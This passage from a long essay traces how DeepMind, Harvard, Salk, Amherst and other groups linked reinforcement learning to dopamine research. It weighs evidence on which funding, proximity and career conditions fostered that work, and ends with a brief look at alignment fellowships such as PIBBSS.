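Dabney, an AI researcher, had the idea to look for the same thing in dopamine neurons. Naoshige Uchida and Clara Kwon Starkweather supplied recordings that Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made for a study published in 2015, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson ran the simulations and analyses. *Nature* received the manuscript in January 2019, about a year and a half after the 2017 algorithm appeared. In the 1990s, going from an algorithm to a paper on dopamine had taken most of a decade.

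In one of the Harvard tasks, mice received a drop of water whose size varied at random among seven values, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers found the reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. A reward of that size produces no prediction error, so the reversal point shows what the neuron was predicting. Under the standard theory, every neuron should have roughly the same reversal point. Instead, some neurons reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. At 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it.

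Noise could produce some variety, so the researchers split the trials randomly into two halves and measured each neuron separately in each half. The two measurements agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. Neurons within the same mouse also differed. Of the 16 neurons from the mouse with the most recordings, 6 responded to the 5-microlitre drop with a burst and 5 with a dip.

In the other task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Mice may like or dislike risk, but under the standard theory that preference should shift all the neurons' responses in the same direction. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odour as if it were better than the average response implied, and 9 as if it were worse. The team estimated that chance would have produced about 3 such neurons in total.

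These findings show that the neurons differ, which is consistent with many theories. The team also ran a more demanding test based on the link between asymmetry and prediction. In the worked example, the cell with an asymmetry of 0.8 has the highest prediction, so neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points, and the team found that they did. To avoid finding a link that the analysis had created, it measured the slopes on one half of the trials and the reversal points on the other. It then treated the neurons as a set of expectiles and worked backwards to the distribution they implied, which had several peaks and resembled that of the rewards the mice had received.

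### How far to trust the result

The sample was small, with forty neurons from a handful of mice, and the Harvard researchers had recorded most of them one at a time, in different sessions. A neuron might therefore have looked optimistic because the mouse was thirsty or hopeful that day. The team gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. How eagerly a mouse licked in anticipation did not predict how optimistic the neuron recorded in that session would be, and in the one case where four neurons were recorded at once, they also differed from each other. The second result is more direct evidence, but it comes from only four cells.

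In a supplement to the paper, Dabney and colleagues examined seven alternative models and variants of their own. For example, if every neuron makes the same prediction but has a different response curve, noise can make the reversal points look different when they are not. Several such models could reproduce the variety in reversal points, but none of the models without a distributional code reproduced the positive link between slope and reversal point. That link makes the paper more persuasive than its sample size would suggest.

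Uchida's own laboratory had drawn a nearly opposite conclusion from the same recordings. In 2016 Neir Eshel and his colleagues there reported that dopamine neurons share one response curve, which each neuron scales up or down. The two analyses use different stretches of time. Over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward, a common curve explains about 80% of the variation. Without the first 200 milliseconds, it explains only 40%. Dabney and colleagues excluded those 200 milliseconds because the neurons first respond to the click of the water feeder, whatever the size of the drop. That is a good reason, but it makes the case for diversity depend heavily on the later part of the response.

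Dips are also hard to measure, as Bayer and Glimcher had found. The size of a bad surprise may be reflected in how long a neuron stays silent. The team therefore repeated the main analyses with a window that extended to one second, and the results held.

### Other explanations of the same cells

The researchers put their data and code online, so critics could work with the same neurons. The theorists Schütt, Kim and Ma started from a different question in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (2024). They asked how a population of neurons should share out a limited number of spikes to convey as much as possible about rewards. Researchers have asked this about vision and hearing for decades.

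The best arrangement has neurons with thresholds spread across the range of rewards, as distributional learning does. It also has features that Dabney's theory would need modification to explain. A neuron that responds only to large rewards is seldom active, so it can have a higher maximum firing rate. Its response should also rise more gradually, because large rewards are rarer and fine distinctions between them are less useful. Schütt and colleagues found both patterns in 39 of the Harvard neurons. The efficient code also explained the link between slope and reversal point, which had been the best evidence for the distributional theory.

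This weakens the claim that only distributional learning could produce such data. But the damage to the theory is smaller than it first appears, because an efficient population has to learn where to place its thresholds, and the rule that Schütt and colleagues derived for this closely resembles the distributional one. One theory may describe the arrangement's purpose and the other how the brain acquires it. However, the real neurons' responses rose more gradually than the efficient code predicts.

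Within a year of the *Nature* paper, Peter Dayan and Alexandre Pouget, who had worked together in Sejnowski's laboratory, raised a different problem with its mechanism, though they accepted its broad claim. In the distributional algorithm, each error depends on a sample from the predictions that other cells make about the next moment, and it is unclear how a real cell would obtain one. In *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (2020), Tano, Dayan and Pouget proposed a code in which each unit needs only its own earlier and later predictions. The units differ in how sensitive they are to reward size and how far ahead they predict, and a later stage can reconstruct the distribution from their combined predictions.

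### From dopamine to the striatum

A better test was to look for the distribution in the cells that dopamine is supposed to teach. Most of these are in the striatum, where the standard theory has the brain store average values. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, describe a study from Harvard that *Nature* published in 2025. Mice learned that some odours always brought 4 microlitres of water, while others brought 2 or 6 at even odds. The average is 4 in each case, and the mice licked equally for both. In the distributional account, the predictions for the sure reward are all 4, but for the gamble they spread out:

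V = 2 + 4τ, or 2.8, 4 and 5.2 for asymmetries of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8

The researchers recorded 13,997 neurons from 12 mice, far more than the earlier 40. Activity across the population distinguished the gamble from the sure reward, in much the same way for different odours that signalled the same thing. Surprisingly few individual neurons reliably encoded the variance, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many cells.

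Before training, the team had also destroyed many of the dopamine neurons supplying one side of the striatum in some mice. In recordings from that side, the gamble and the sure reward were harder to tell apart, but rewarded and unrewarded odours could still be distinguished. The result supports a role for dopamine in learning the spread of rewards. It also raises a question about the older theory that the brain uses dopamine to learn the average. Some dopamine neurons may have survived, or the intact side may have passed the information across, but Lowet and colleagues also mention the more radical possibility that the brain can learn averages without dopamine.

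The study also suggested why the striatum has two main types of neuron, D1 and D2, that dopamine affects in opposite ways. Connections onto D1 cells tend to strengthen after a burst of dopamine, and connections onto D2 cells after a dip, so D1 cells should end up with optimistic predictions and D2 cells with pessimistic ones. Imaging of each type fitted this idea, and when the researchers switched either type on or off with light, the mice's licking changed roughly as the model predicted. A close variant of the model fitted the licking about equally well, so it is still unclear exactly which statistic the brain learns.

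All six authors were at Harvard, so a university laboratory had taken up an idea from DeepMind and could now develop it alone. In *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning*, written for the website of their department, Harvard MCB, Adam Lowet and Uchida say that biologists did not know of these principles until they applied methods from AI.

Other groups have extended the theory in several directions:

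- *The cortex.* *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, a 2024 study whose authors include Kurth-Nelson and Dayan, found optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. It also tested learning as it happened, and found that neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.
- *Depression.* *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) proposes that the dopamine neurons still active in a depressed brain may be mostly pessimistic ones. This is so far a theory with no direct test.
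- *Wiring.* Uchida's group has traced the calculation of the prediction error to a circuit of just two cell types, in which D1 neurons feed dopamine neurons, as The Transmitter reported this year. The finding concerns the standard theory, but it suggests where to look for the matching of optimistic predictions with optimistic dopamine cells.

The benefit to AI was modest. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), DeepMind's own account for general readers, describes it as "increased confidence" that AI research is on the right track. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson hoped that further neuroscience would eventually feed back into AI.

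### The prefrontal cortex as a learned learner

The team's other major theory also began with an algorithm, meta-reinforcement learning. In 2016 Jane Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and others at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each step to the next, on a long series of related tasks. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the network's connections. By the end of training, the network could master a new task of the same kind within a few tries, even when the researchers froze its connections. It therefore had to hold what it learned about the new task in its activity.

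Two years later the group proposed that the brain does the same, with dopamine slowly training a network in the prefrontal cortex. They showed that DeepMind's network could reproduce a classic result from the 1940s. Harry Harlow had given monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, and in each pair the same object always hid food. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn each pair. After hundreds of pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were nearly always right from the second, because they had learned how such problems work.

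The theory was also relevant to Daw, Niv and Dayan's distinction between habit and planning. In the two-step task, the network behaved like a planner even though the researchers had trained it with a model-free method. If the brain works this way, planning may not need a separate learning system, and the mixture of signals that Daw's group found in the striatum seems less surprising.

A flexible network's ability to reproduce known results is weak evidence for the theory, because the network could probably have reproduced other results too. In 2023, Ryoma Hattori, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues ran a stronger test, which the theory could easily have failed, using mice that learned over many sessions to follow changing rewards. Blocking changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, impaired the slow improvement across sessions. In expert mice, the same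 treatment left trial-by-trial learning intact, as expected if fast learning depends on neural activity. The experiment covered only one region and one kind of task.

### Did experience replay come from the brain?

DeepMind's first famous program, the deep Q-network of 2013, learned Atari games from pixels using a method called experience replay. After each step, the program stored what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it saw next. It then trained on a random sample of these memories rather than only the latest step. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Random sampling avoids this and lets the program learn from each memory many times. In the 2015 *Nature* paper on the program, removing replay cut the score on the game Breakout from about 317 to 10.

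That paper called replay biologically inspired, and the brain does something similar. When a rat sleeps after exploring a maze, cells in its hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from the day. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the hippocampus stores specific events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns general patterns slowly and would otherwise suffer the same overwriting. In Stachenfeld's example, remembering where you usually park depends more on the cortex, and remembering where you parked today more on the hippocampus.

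Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, introduced experience replay in 1992 to make better use of a robot's limited experience by reusing it rather than discarding it. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats came two years later, so the dates don't support the idea that reinforcement learning simply borrowed replay from neuroscience.

Brain research may still have influenced DeepMind's decision to revive replay, a technique that was then twenty years old. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, and several of his colleagues knew McClelland's theory well. Influencing the choice of an existing idea would be a weaker contribution than supplying the idea. The engineers also had a strong practical reason to try replay, and nobody can say whether they would have done so without the neuroscience.

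Later, ideas moved from AI to neuroscience at least as much as in the other direction. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used reinforcement learning to work out which memories an animal ought to replay. They calculated the value of replaying a memory by multiplying gain (how much the replay would improve a future choice) by need (how often the animal is likely to face that choice). They used this rule to explain why rats replay some routes forwards and others backwards.

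### After the company's interests changed

When Middlebrooks interviewed Stachenfeld in 2024, he pointed out that she was describing much of DeepMind's neuroscience work in the past tense. When he asked whether the company had failed in its original mission, she laughed and said "I guess", then disagreed. She said the neuroscientists had "largely been pivoting" to other subjects.

Stachenfeld attributes this mostly to the success of scaling. Researchers at OpenAI had shown that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, and other work suggested that some abilities appear only in large models. For a company with money to spend, scaling was a far more reliable investment than searching biology for new methods. She sees the shift as a sensible response to the evidence and thinks interest may return. Google had also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its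 other main AI laboratory, in 2023, after ChatGPT made competition in language models urgent.

Botvinick turned to policy and later moved to Anthropic. Stachenfeld stayed at DeepMind, where much of her research turned to practical problems, such as predicting turbulent flows and helping to design bridges and aeroplanes. Her projects at Columbia tend to be about the brain, so her university post let her continue the neuroscience when the company had less use for it.

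DeepMind's best-known scientific team, which built AlphaFold, has since broken up as well. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and it won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that some members left, including Jumper, who went to Anthropic, while others moved to other projects at Google or to its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind replied that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that showed how well AlphaFold worked, was not surprised, because the company had picked a problem with a clear endpoint and had reached it.

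Neuroscience has no comparable endpoint. Nobody will announce that dopamine is solved, so a manager can't cite success as a reason to end the work or a benchmark score as a reason to continue it. AlphaFold does show how a company can leave a field with others able to continue the work. DeepMind had already released the model for academic use, and outside groups were building on it. It did something similar on a small scale when it published the dopamine data and code.

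In August 2026 Hassabis, the founder who had made brain science part of DeepMind's plan, stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (*Fortune*), reports that he became chairman, while *Scientific American* reports that he became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The reported reasons for the change were delayed models and competition over coding tools, and did not involve neuroscience.

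Stachenfeld compares this with Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory, which did celebrated basic research until a reorganisation changed its direction. She notes that grant funding can also be unreliable, but thinks a company may change its priorities faster. The dates support her view, since only seven years separate the 2017 algorithm from her interview, and the Harvard study that properly tested the theory came out a year later. The Gatsby Unit, by comparison, has kept its core funding since 1998.

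Within four years of Botvinick's arrival, DeepMind's neuroscience team had produced two theories that other laboratories are still testing. Neuroscience got most of the scientific benefit, though, and an AI company had little commercial reason to keep paying for the research once larger models offered a surer return. The work continued after the team ended because researchers elsewhere, including at Harvard and UCL, had the animals, the data and their own reasons to pursue it.

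## Working out which conditions mattered

DeepMind's team lost its company's support within a decade, the Gatsby Unit has kept its grant since 1998, and Sejnowski's two postdocs shared a laboratory for only about two years. Since groups this different all did lasting work, some conditions their founders and alumni recommend can't have been necessary. Groups outside the best-known institutions help show which ones, as do studies that follow many researchers, including those who failed.

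### The Amherst group

Barto and Sutton developed TD learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, not at any of these places. The project began with an unorthodox theory of the brain from Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at an Air Force avionics laboratory. Klopf thought biologists overemphasized homeostasis, the tendency of living things to hold quantities such as body temperature steady. He argued that an animal instead tries to maximize something like pleasure, and that each of its neurons does the same. Most theorists at the time treated neurons as logic gates, and Barto remembers the proposal as "a kind of a crazy idea".

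Klopf got the Air Force to fund an investigation of his ideas, as Barto recounts in Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. The Air Force's office for basic research began funding the project in 1977, and the National Science Foundation took over later. Three professors at the University of Massachusetts Amherst led it: Michael Arbib, who had founded the university's Center for Systems Neuroscience; William Kilmer, who had worked with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch; and Nico Spinelli, a physician and neurophysiologist. They hired Barto, a computer scientist, as a postdoc. Sutton soon joined as a doctoral student with a degree in psychology and a minor in computer science. He had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Amherst, as Sutton recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations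 of Reinforcement Learning*.

The group rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept his distinction between learning from correct answers and learning from rewards. Most learning programs of the time trained on examples with correct answers, so they could calculate how far each response was from the right one. A reward carries less information. Barto compares it to a film's score on a review site, which shows the director how well critics liked the film but not what would have improved it. A learner that gets only a score has to try different things and see what happens. If the score arrives late, the learner also has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. This is the credit assignment problem, the subject of Sutton's 1984 thesis on TD learning.

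Barto and Sutton had about five years of nearly complete freedom. Barto did not teach, nobody pressed them to publish, and the Air Force required only annual reports and a final one. The professors were available for advice but otherwise left them alone. Within a few years the pair had published in *Psychological Review*, a leading psychology journal, and UMass Amherst singles out that 1981 paper as the breakthrough. Few people cited their work at first, though, so a funder who judged it by early citations might well have stopped paying.

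Barto wrote his account to defend federal funding for basic research, so he had a reason to stress the freedom. Even so, the Amherst group's work shows that researchers could produce the algorithm without a famous institute, an AI company or new recordings from animals. The group relied on decades of published conditioning experiments. It also had neuroscientists close by, so its success is not evidence that theorists can work well in isolation.

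As at Salk, a senior scientist set a broad question about the brain, then left two or three junior people to answer it. The work at the two places is also directly linked, because Montague and colleagues cite Klopf's 1982 book and several papers by Sutton and Barto for the learning rule in their dopamine model.

### Other routes to the dopamine theory

In 1995, a year before that model appeared in full, James Houk, James Adams and Barto published a similar account. Houk and Adams were at Northwestern University in Chicago, and Barto was still in Amherst. Houk, a physiologist, had already worked with Barto on models of the cerebellum. The three proposed that patches of the striatum called striosomes act as the critic, which predicts reward, and that the tissue around them acts as the actor. In their circuit, a cue that predicts reward first excites the dopamine neurons by an indirect path.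 A slower, direct path then inhibits them long enough to cancel their response to the reward itself. This matches the recordings from Schultz's monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fired in a burst at the cue but not at the juice. Later anatomical work has cast doubt on this wiring, but it was meant to explain the same signal that the Salk group had proposed.

This case is strong evidence that a shared building was not necessary, since the three authors worked several hundred miles apart. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could have found the theory, because one of the three had helped invent TD learning. They also used the same recordings as the Salk group, and Schultz and his co-workers contributed a chapter to the book in which the model appeared.

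In 1994, Karl Friston, Giulio Tononi, Gerald Edelman and two colleagues published another model from the Neurosciences Institute, which Edelman directed. They simulated a brain with a "value system", a group of cells that responds to events that matter for survival and broadcasts a signal that adjusts connections elsewhere. Their main step was to let the connections onto the value system change too, so that a neutral cue could acquire value and the system's response could pass from one kind of cue to another. The model learned to turn its gaze towards a target, a task close to one the Salk group had simulated a year earlier.

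Edelman had also mentored Montague, so the Salk work and the institute's model probably have some shared origins. The Chicago and Amherst model is therefore the clearer example of independent development.

Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg was a conventional physiology laboratory. It had no AI researchers, no programme for mixing fields, and none of the other features that people admire in the other places. Its strength was careful experiments. In one, which Schultz published with Ranulfo Romo in 1990, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple on a wire. Dopamine neurons fired when its fingers touched the apple, but not during the reach or when its fingers met a bare wire, so they were not responding simply to movement or touch. More than 80% of the neurons behaved this way. When the opening of the box's door came to signal food, 77% of them fired when it opened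 and no longer when the monkey touched the apple.

Recordings showing that the neural response shifts from the reward to its predictor were already in print the year Montague arrived at Salk. A funder who supported only mixed teams would not have paid for them.

By 1995, three groups had proposed that diffuse systems such as dopamine broadcast a learned signal of value, and two of them had identified the signal as the TD error. The theory therefore didn't depend on any single place. If Dayan and Montague had never met, somebody else would probably have established it a few years later, perhaps in a form that fit the recordings less closely.

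### Six groups compared

| Group | Who joined | How they learned the second field | Who set the problem | Source of the data | How long the money lasted | Shared building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amherst, from 1977 | A computer scientist and a psychology graduate | Reading, with neuroscientists nearby | Klopf | Published conditioning experiments | About five years free of other duties | Yes, with neuroscientists |
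| Salk, early 1990s | A mathematician and a biologist | Teaching each other | The laboratory | Schultz's published recordings | About two years together | Yes for the pair, but not with Schultz |
| Fribourg, 1980s–1990s | Physiologists | They did not need to | Schultz | Their own monkeys | More than a decade, from many funders | No theorists |
| Sloan and Swartz centres | Physicists, mathematicians and engineers | Working in experimental laboratories | Fellows and their hosts | The host laboratories | 1994–2025, with fellowships of a few years | Yes |
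| Gatsby Unit | Theorists, and students strong in mathematics | Courses, seminars and colleagues | Each researcher | Mainly other UCL groups | Since 1998, with a review about every five years | Only since 2015 |
| DeepMind | AI researchers and neuroscientists | Working with each other | The team, within the company's aims | A Harvard laboratory | Less than a decade | Yes for the team, but not with Harvard |

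The columns on money and buildings match the results surprisingly poorly. Two years together were enough at Salk because most of what was needed already existed. The Gatsby Unit did its best-known studies of reward in people before it shared a building with experimenters, though the brain scanners were only a few doors away.

The Sloan and Swartz centres had nearly everything that alumni of the other groups recommend, including patient funders, good data and daily contact with experimentalists, yet they produced very little work on reward. They had no shared question about reward, whereas Salk and Amherst each started with a definite question.

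### Money that tolerates failure

The best-measured evidence on funding concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supported Sejnowski's laboratory. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Hughes investigators with scientists who depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Hughes funds a scientist rather than a specific project, usually for at least five years, and is lenient if the first years go badly. Standard federal grants are for projects with aims set in advance, and a scientist who does not deliver may well lose the funding.

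Hughes chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would have overstated its effect. The economists used a control group of scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the Hughes investigators'. They compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment. The Hughes investigators' total output rose by an estimated 39% relative to the control group, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 96%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before, which is what one would expect if they had started to take risks.

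Hughes may have seen promise in its investigators that doesn't show up in a publication record, and weighting can't correct for that. They also get more money and prestige as well as more freedom, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from the freedom. The comparison is still much better evidence than fond memories of a laboratory, and it agrees with what happened at Amherst and Salk.

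The evidence comes from comparing appointments of several years with shorter, stricter grants, so it does not show that a research unit needs a guarantee lasting decades. Nobody seems to have compared five years of freedom with twenty-five.

### Shared space

Most studies of shared space can't easily show whether proximity leads to collaboration, because people who want to work together arrange to be near each other. Christian Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying laboratory moves at Jussieu, a large scientific campus in Paris. Asbestos removal there began in 1997 and forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years. They often moved at short notice and had little say in where they went, so many got neighbours they had not chosen.

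Two laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to collaborate as before. The effect came mostly from pairs that had been unlikely to meet in other ways, such as at conferences. When a later move separated two laboratories, their collaboration did not fall significantly. Proximity seems to matter much more for finding a partner than for keeping one. Montague and Dayan fit this pattern well, since they wrote their most important papers after leaving Salk.

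A 3.5-fold increase in collaboration can still be small in absolute terms. If one pair of laboratories in a hundred would have collaborated anyway, being neighbours raises that to three or four, so moving laboratories next to each other at random is an expensive way to start a few partnerships. Neighbours were also 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, but they took on more weak projects. Across the campus, the moves made laboratories do more of their research alone.

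There are cheaper ways to bring researchers together. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists at one university to rooms for a 90-minute session. Those who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, describes a similar finding in a study of mathematicians, who are more likely to cite people they know, especially people in other branches of the subject. Since 2000, living nearby has made no difference to citations after accounting for whether two mathematicians know each other.

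*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) is the largest study of distance between collaborators, covering 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Lin, Frey and Wu called a paper disruptive if later papers that cited it tended not to cite the older work it had built on, a sign that it had replaced that work rather than extended it. Teams in a single city produced disruptive papers 28% of the time, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

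Much of that gap comes from differences between the teams. When the researchers accounted for field, period, team size and other factors, and compared the same authors in different teams, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%. With so many papers, the remaining difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is less than one percentage point. The study also counts teams in the same city as "onsite". By this measure, the Gatsby Unit had been onsite with every laboratory in London since 1998, so the study can't show whether it should have moved into one of their buildings.

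Distance has a larger effect on what people do within a team. Nearly 90,000 papers in the sample included statements of who had done what. The same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of papers written with people in the same city, but in only 51% of those written at a distance. Two remote authors with equal citation records conceived the research together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times the citations of the other. The difference in seniority had no such effect in teams from a single city. So a remote postdoc is more likely to get a technical task and less likely to learn how to choose a problem.

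Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, looked more directly at how ideas pass between fields. They asked authors in 15 disciplines to rate how much works they had cited had influenced their papers, and collected ratings for about 12,000 works. Work from the authors' own institutions had the most influence, especially when its subject was distant from their own. Knowing the other author personally multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by about 1.8, hearing the work in a talk by about 1.7, and finding it in a database by only 1.1.

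These results somewhat overstate the influence of proximity. A chemist has little reason to cite a linguist down the corridor unless the linguist's work mattered, whereas people often cite strangers in their own field out of duty. The survey covered only cited works, so it missed nearby colleagues who had no influence.

Treating the pandemic as a natural experiment has not settled much. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, examined 1.6 million preprints and found that co-authors have been further apart since 2021, and that citations in a preprint's first year have declined since 2020. They suspect that the lack of face-to-face contact lowered quality, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from everything else that changed in those years. Lin and colleagues found that papers by distant co-authors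 get more citations on average, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

### Moving between fields

If contact between fields is valuable, people who change fields might do better work. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. More than a third of the applicants wanted to change subject. The researchers measured the size of each proposed change by comparing the language of published abstracts in the two subjects.

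With grades and other qualifications held equal, an applicant making an average-sized move between subjects was 5.3% less likely to get a place. That is 0.8 percentage points on an admission rate of 15%, about the same effect as a slightly lower grade average. Those who enrolled also took longer to finish, and at any given time were 10.7% less likely to do so than students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as many early papers as everyone else, and these were cited about as often. They were also no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year.

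This is evidence against the idea that retraining people in itself improves their research. But it doesn't fully cover the cases that matter most here. One successful outsider can change a field, as Dayan did, and a test of who reaches the top fifth would not detect a career that rare. A measure based on early citations would also have missed Barto and Sutton. Most of these students enrolled in an ordinary department, without a programme designed for newcomers.

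Applicants with a referee who published in the new field seemed to avoid about three quarters of the admission penalty. This estimate is shaky because it was statistically significant on two of the study's three measures of distance but not on the main one. The effect makes sense, though, since such a referee can vouch that the applicant knows what the new subject involves. Sutton's contact with Klopf was a similar link.

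There is less evidence on institutes that mix fields deliberately. *Membership in team science institute enhances diversity of researchers' collaboration networks* (Barley, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers published more, and with more co-authors, after they joined an institute set up for interdisciplinary teams. The study covers a single institute, which may well have recruited people whose careers were already advancing quickly. Researchers can also gain co-authors from more departments without a two-way exchange between fields.

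### Talent, timing and the missing failures

Perhaps the institutions hardly mattered, because people like Dayan, Sutton and Hassabis would have succeeded anywhere. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) gives this some support. After professors moved to another university, they published about as many papers as their earlier records predicted, and those papers received about as many citations. The clearest change was in their collaborators, but the share of new ones rose by only about two percentage points.

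Christopher Watkins managed without the right institution. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he describes himself as a "thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student" at Cambridge, where he tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. He left for a job at Philips Research Labs in Surrey, where he worked on expert systems and kept thinking about learning in general, and later completed his thesis on Q-learning.

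But professors have usually settled on a subject before they move, while Dayan, Montague and Sutton were still at the stage of choosing one. Place may affect what people work on more than how much they achieve. Catalini found that laboratories' topics grew more alike when they were neighbours and less alike when they were separated. He also quotes the economist Robert Solow, who said that having an office near Paul Samuelson's had turned him from statistics towards economics. Had Solow stayed in statistics, he would presumably have been distinguished there too. Talent is therefore a strong explanation for these researchers' success, but a weak one for why it came in work linking reinforcement learning and neuroscience.

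Timing is harder to dismiss. Sutton published the standard paper on TD learning in 1988, the food-box experiments came out in 1990, and the first abstract linking the algorithm to the brain's diffuse systems followed in 1992. Once both the algorithm and the experiments were in print, several people quickly connected them. At DeepMind, too, the distributional algorithm and the Harvard recordings both existed before anyone compared them. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the connection between TD learning and dopamine "is really obvious when you see the data". In the same interview, Sutton agreed that it was obvious in retrospect but called it a huge insight.

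Sutton seems closer to the truth. Schultz's group had the data and at first interpreted some of them differently. Thousands of people could have read both literatures, but only a handful made the connection. Timing explains why the discovery came in the early 1990s rather than the 1970s, but not who made it. Everyone who made it had a close colleague in the other field or had already learned both subjects. An institution can employ people who will notice when an algorithm fits the data, even though it can't produce either one on demand.

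The most serious difficulty is that people study the groups that succeeded. Nobody has a list of the mathematicians and biologists who shared a laboratory for two years and produced nothing. Suppose there were 100 such pairs, that 10 of them succeeded, and that 9 of those 10 had patient funding. That sounds impressive, but everything depends on the 90 that failed:

| Failed pairs with patient funding | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
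|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 9 of 90, or 10% | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| 45 of 90 | 9 of 54, or 17% | 1 of 46, or 2% |

The funding made no difference in the first row and an enormous difference in the second. The successes look identical in both, so interviewing more winners would not help to tell the two apart.

Comparisons within the known cases help a little. The Sloan and Swartz centres did little work on reward despite their advantages, and the Gatsby Unit lost its focus on reward when Dayan left, although it kept its grant and building. Both cases suggest that people and research questions matter more than buildings. The statistical studies of funding, neighbours and doctoral applicants avoid the problem better because they include people who did badly. But they count papers, citations and joint projects, and don't measure whether one field changed its practice because of another.

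### Sorting the conditions

In the ratings below, a condition is well supported if the cases agree on it and at least one study with a credible comparison group supports it, or if the work could hardly have happened without it. A condition is plausible if it fits several cases but has had no proper test. It is unsupported if it has clear counterexamples or no real evidence.

| Condition | Rating | Main reason |
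|---|---|---|
| Several years of freedom, with tolerance of early failure | Well supported | The Hughes comparison; Amherst and Salk |
| Contact between people who would not otherwise meet | Well supported | The Paris moves and the 90-minute sessions |
| Good data, from any laboratory willing to publish or share them | Well supported | Nobody could have tested either dopamine theory without recordings |
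| A definite question, followed by little interference | Plausible | Amherst and Salk had one; the Sloan and Swartz centres had none about reward |
| A close partner or mentor from the other field | Plausible | Nearly every successful case; the uncertain result on referees |
| Working in one place while choosing the problem | Plausible | Remote teams share less of the thinking, though the effect on results is small |
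| Funding guaranteed for decades | Plausible | It kept the Gatsby Unit going, but Salk and DeepMind did without it |
| A permanent building for theorists and experimentalists | Unsupported as a necessity | Salk, DeepMind, and Houk, Adams and Barto |
| Making everyone fluent in both fields | Unsupported | Schultz did not need it, and changing fields brings no average gain |
| Any one institution | Unsupported | Independent models by 1995 |

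People who run institutes would probably rank the building higher in the table. They have a case, since a building is one way to provide the contact that the Paris study supports, and junior people may gain most from it. But the same study found that established partnerships survive separation, so a year or two in the same corridor may provide most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

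## What AI alignment already does to bring in brain scientists

Alignment organisations already recruit from other sciences, mostly through fellowships of three or four months. These fellowships can introduce people who would not otherwise have met, and the study of laboratory moves in Paris suggests that this is worth doing. But they give people much less time to teach each other than the two years Dayan and Montague had.

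### Fellowships and grants

PIBBSS ("principles of intelligent behavior in biological and social systems") is the fellowship most clearly meant for brain scientists. Since 2022 it has paired researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and linguistics with mentors in AI safety. This winter's programme, in Cape Town, takes about 20 fellows for three months and pays $3,000 a month plus housing, workday meals and a return flight. It is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, who don't need a project because the staff help them develop one and find a mentor. More than 73 people have completed the fellowship, and some now work at Anthropic, Google or universities.

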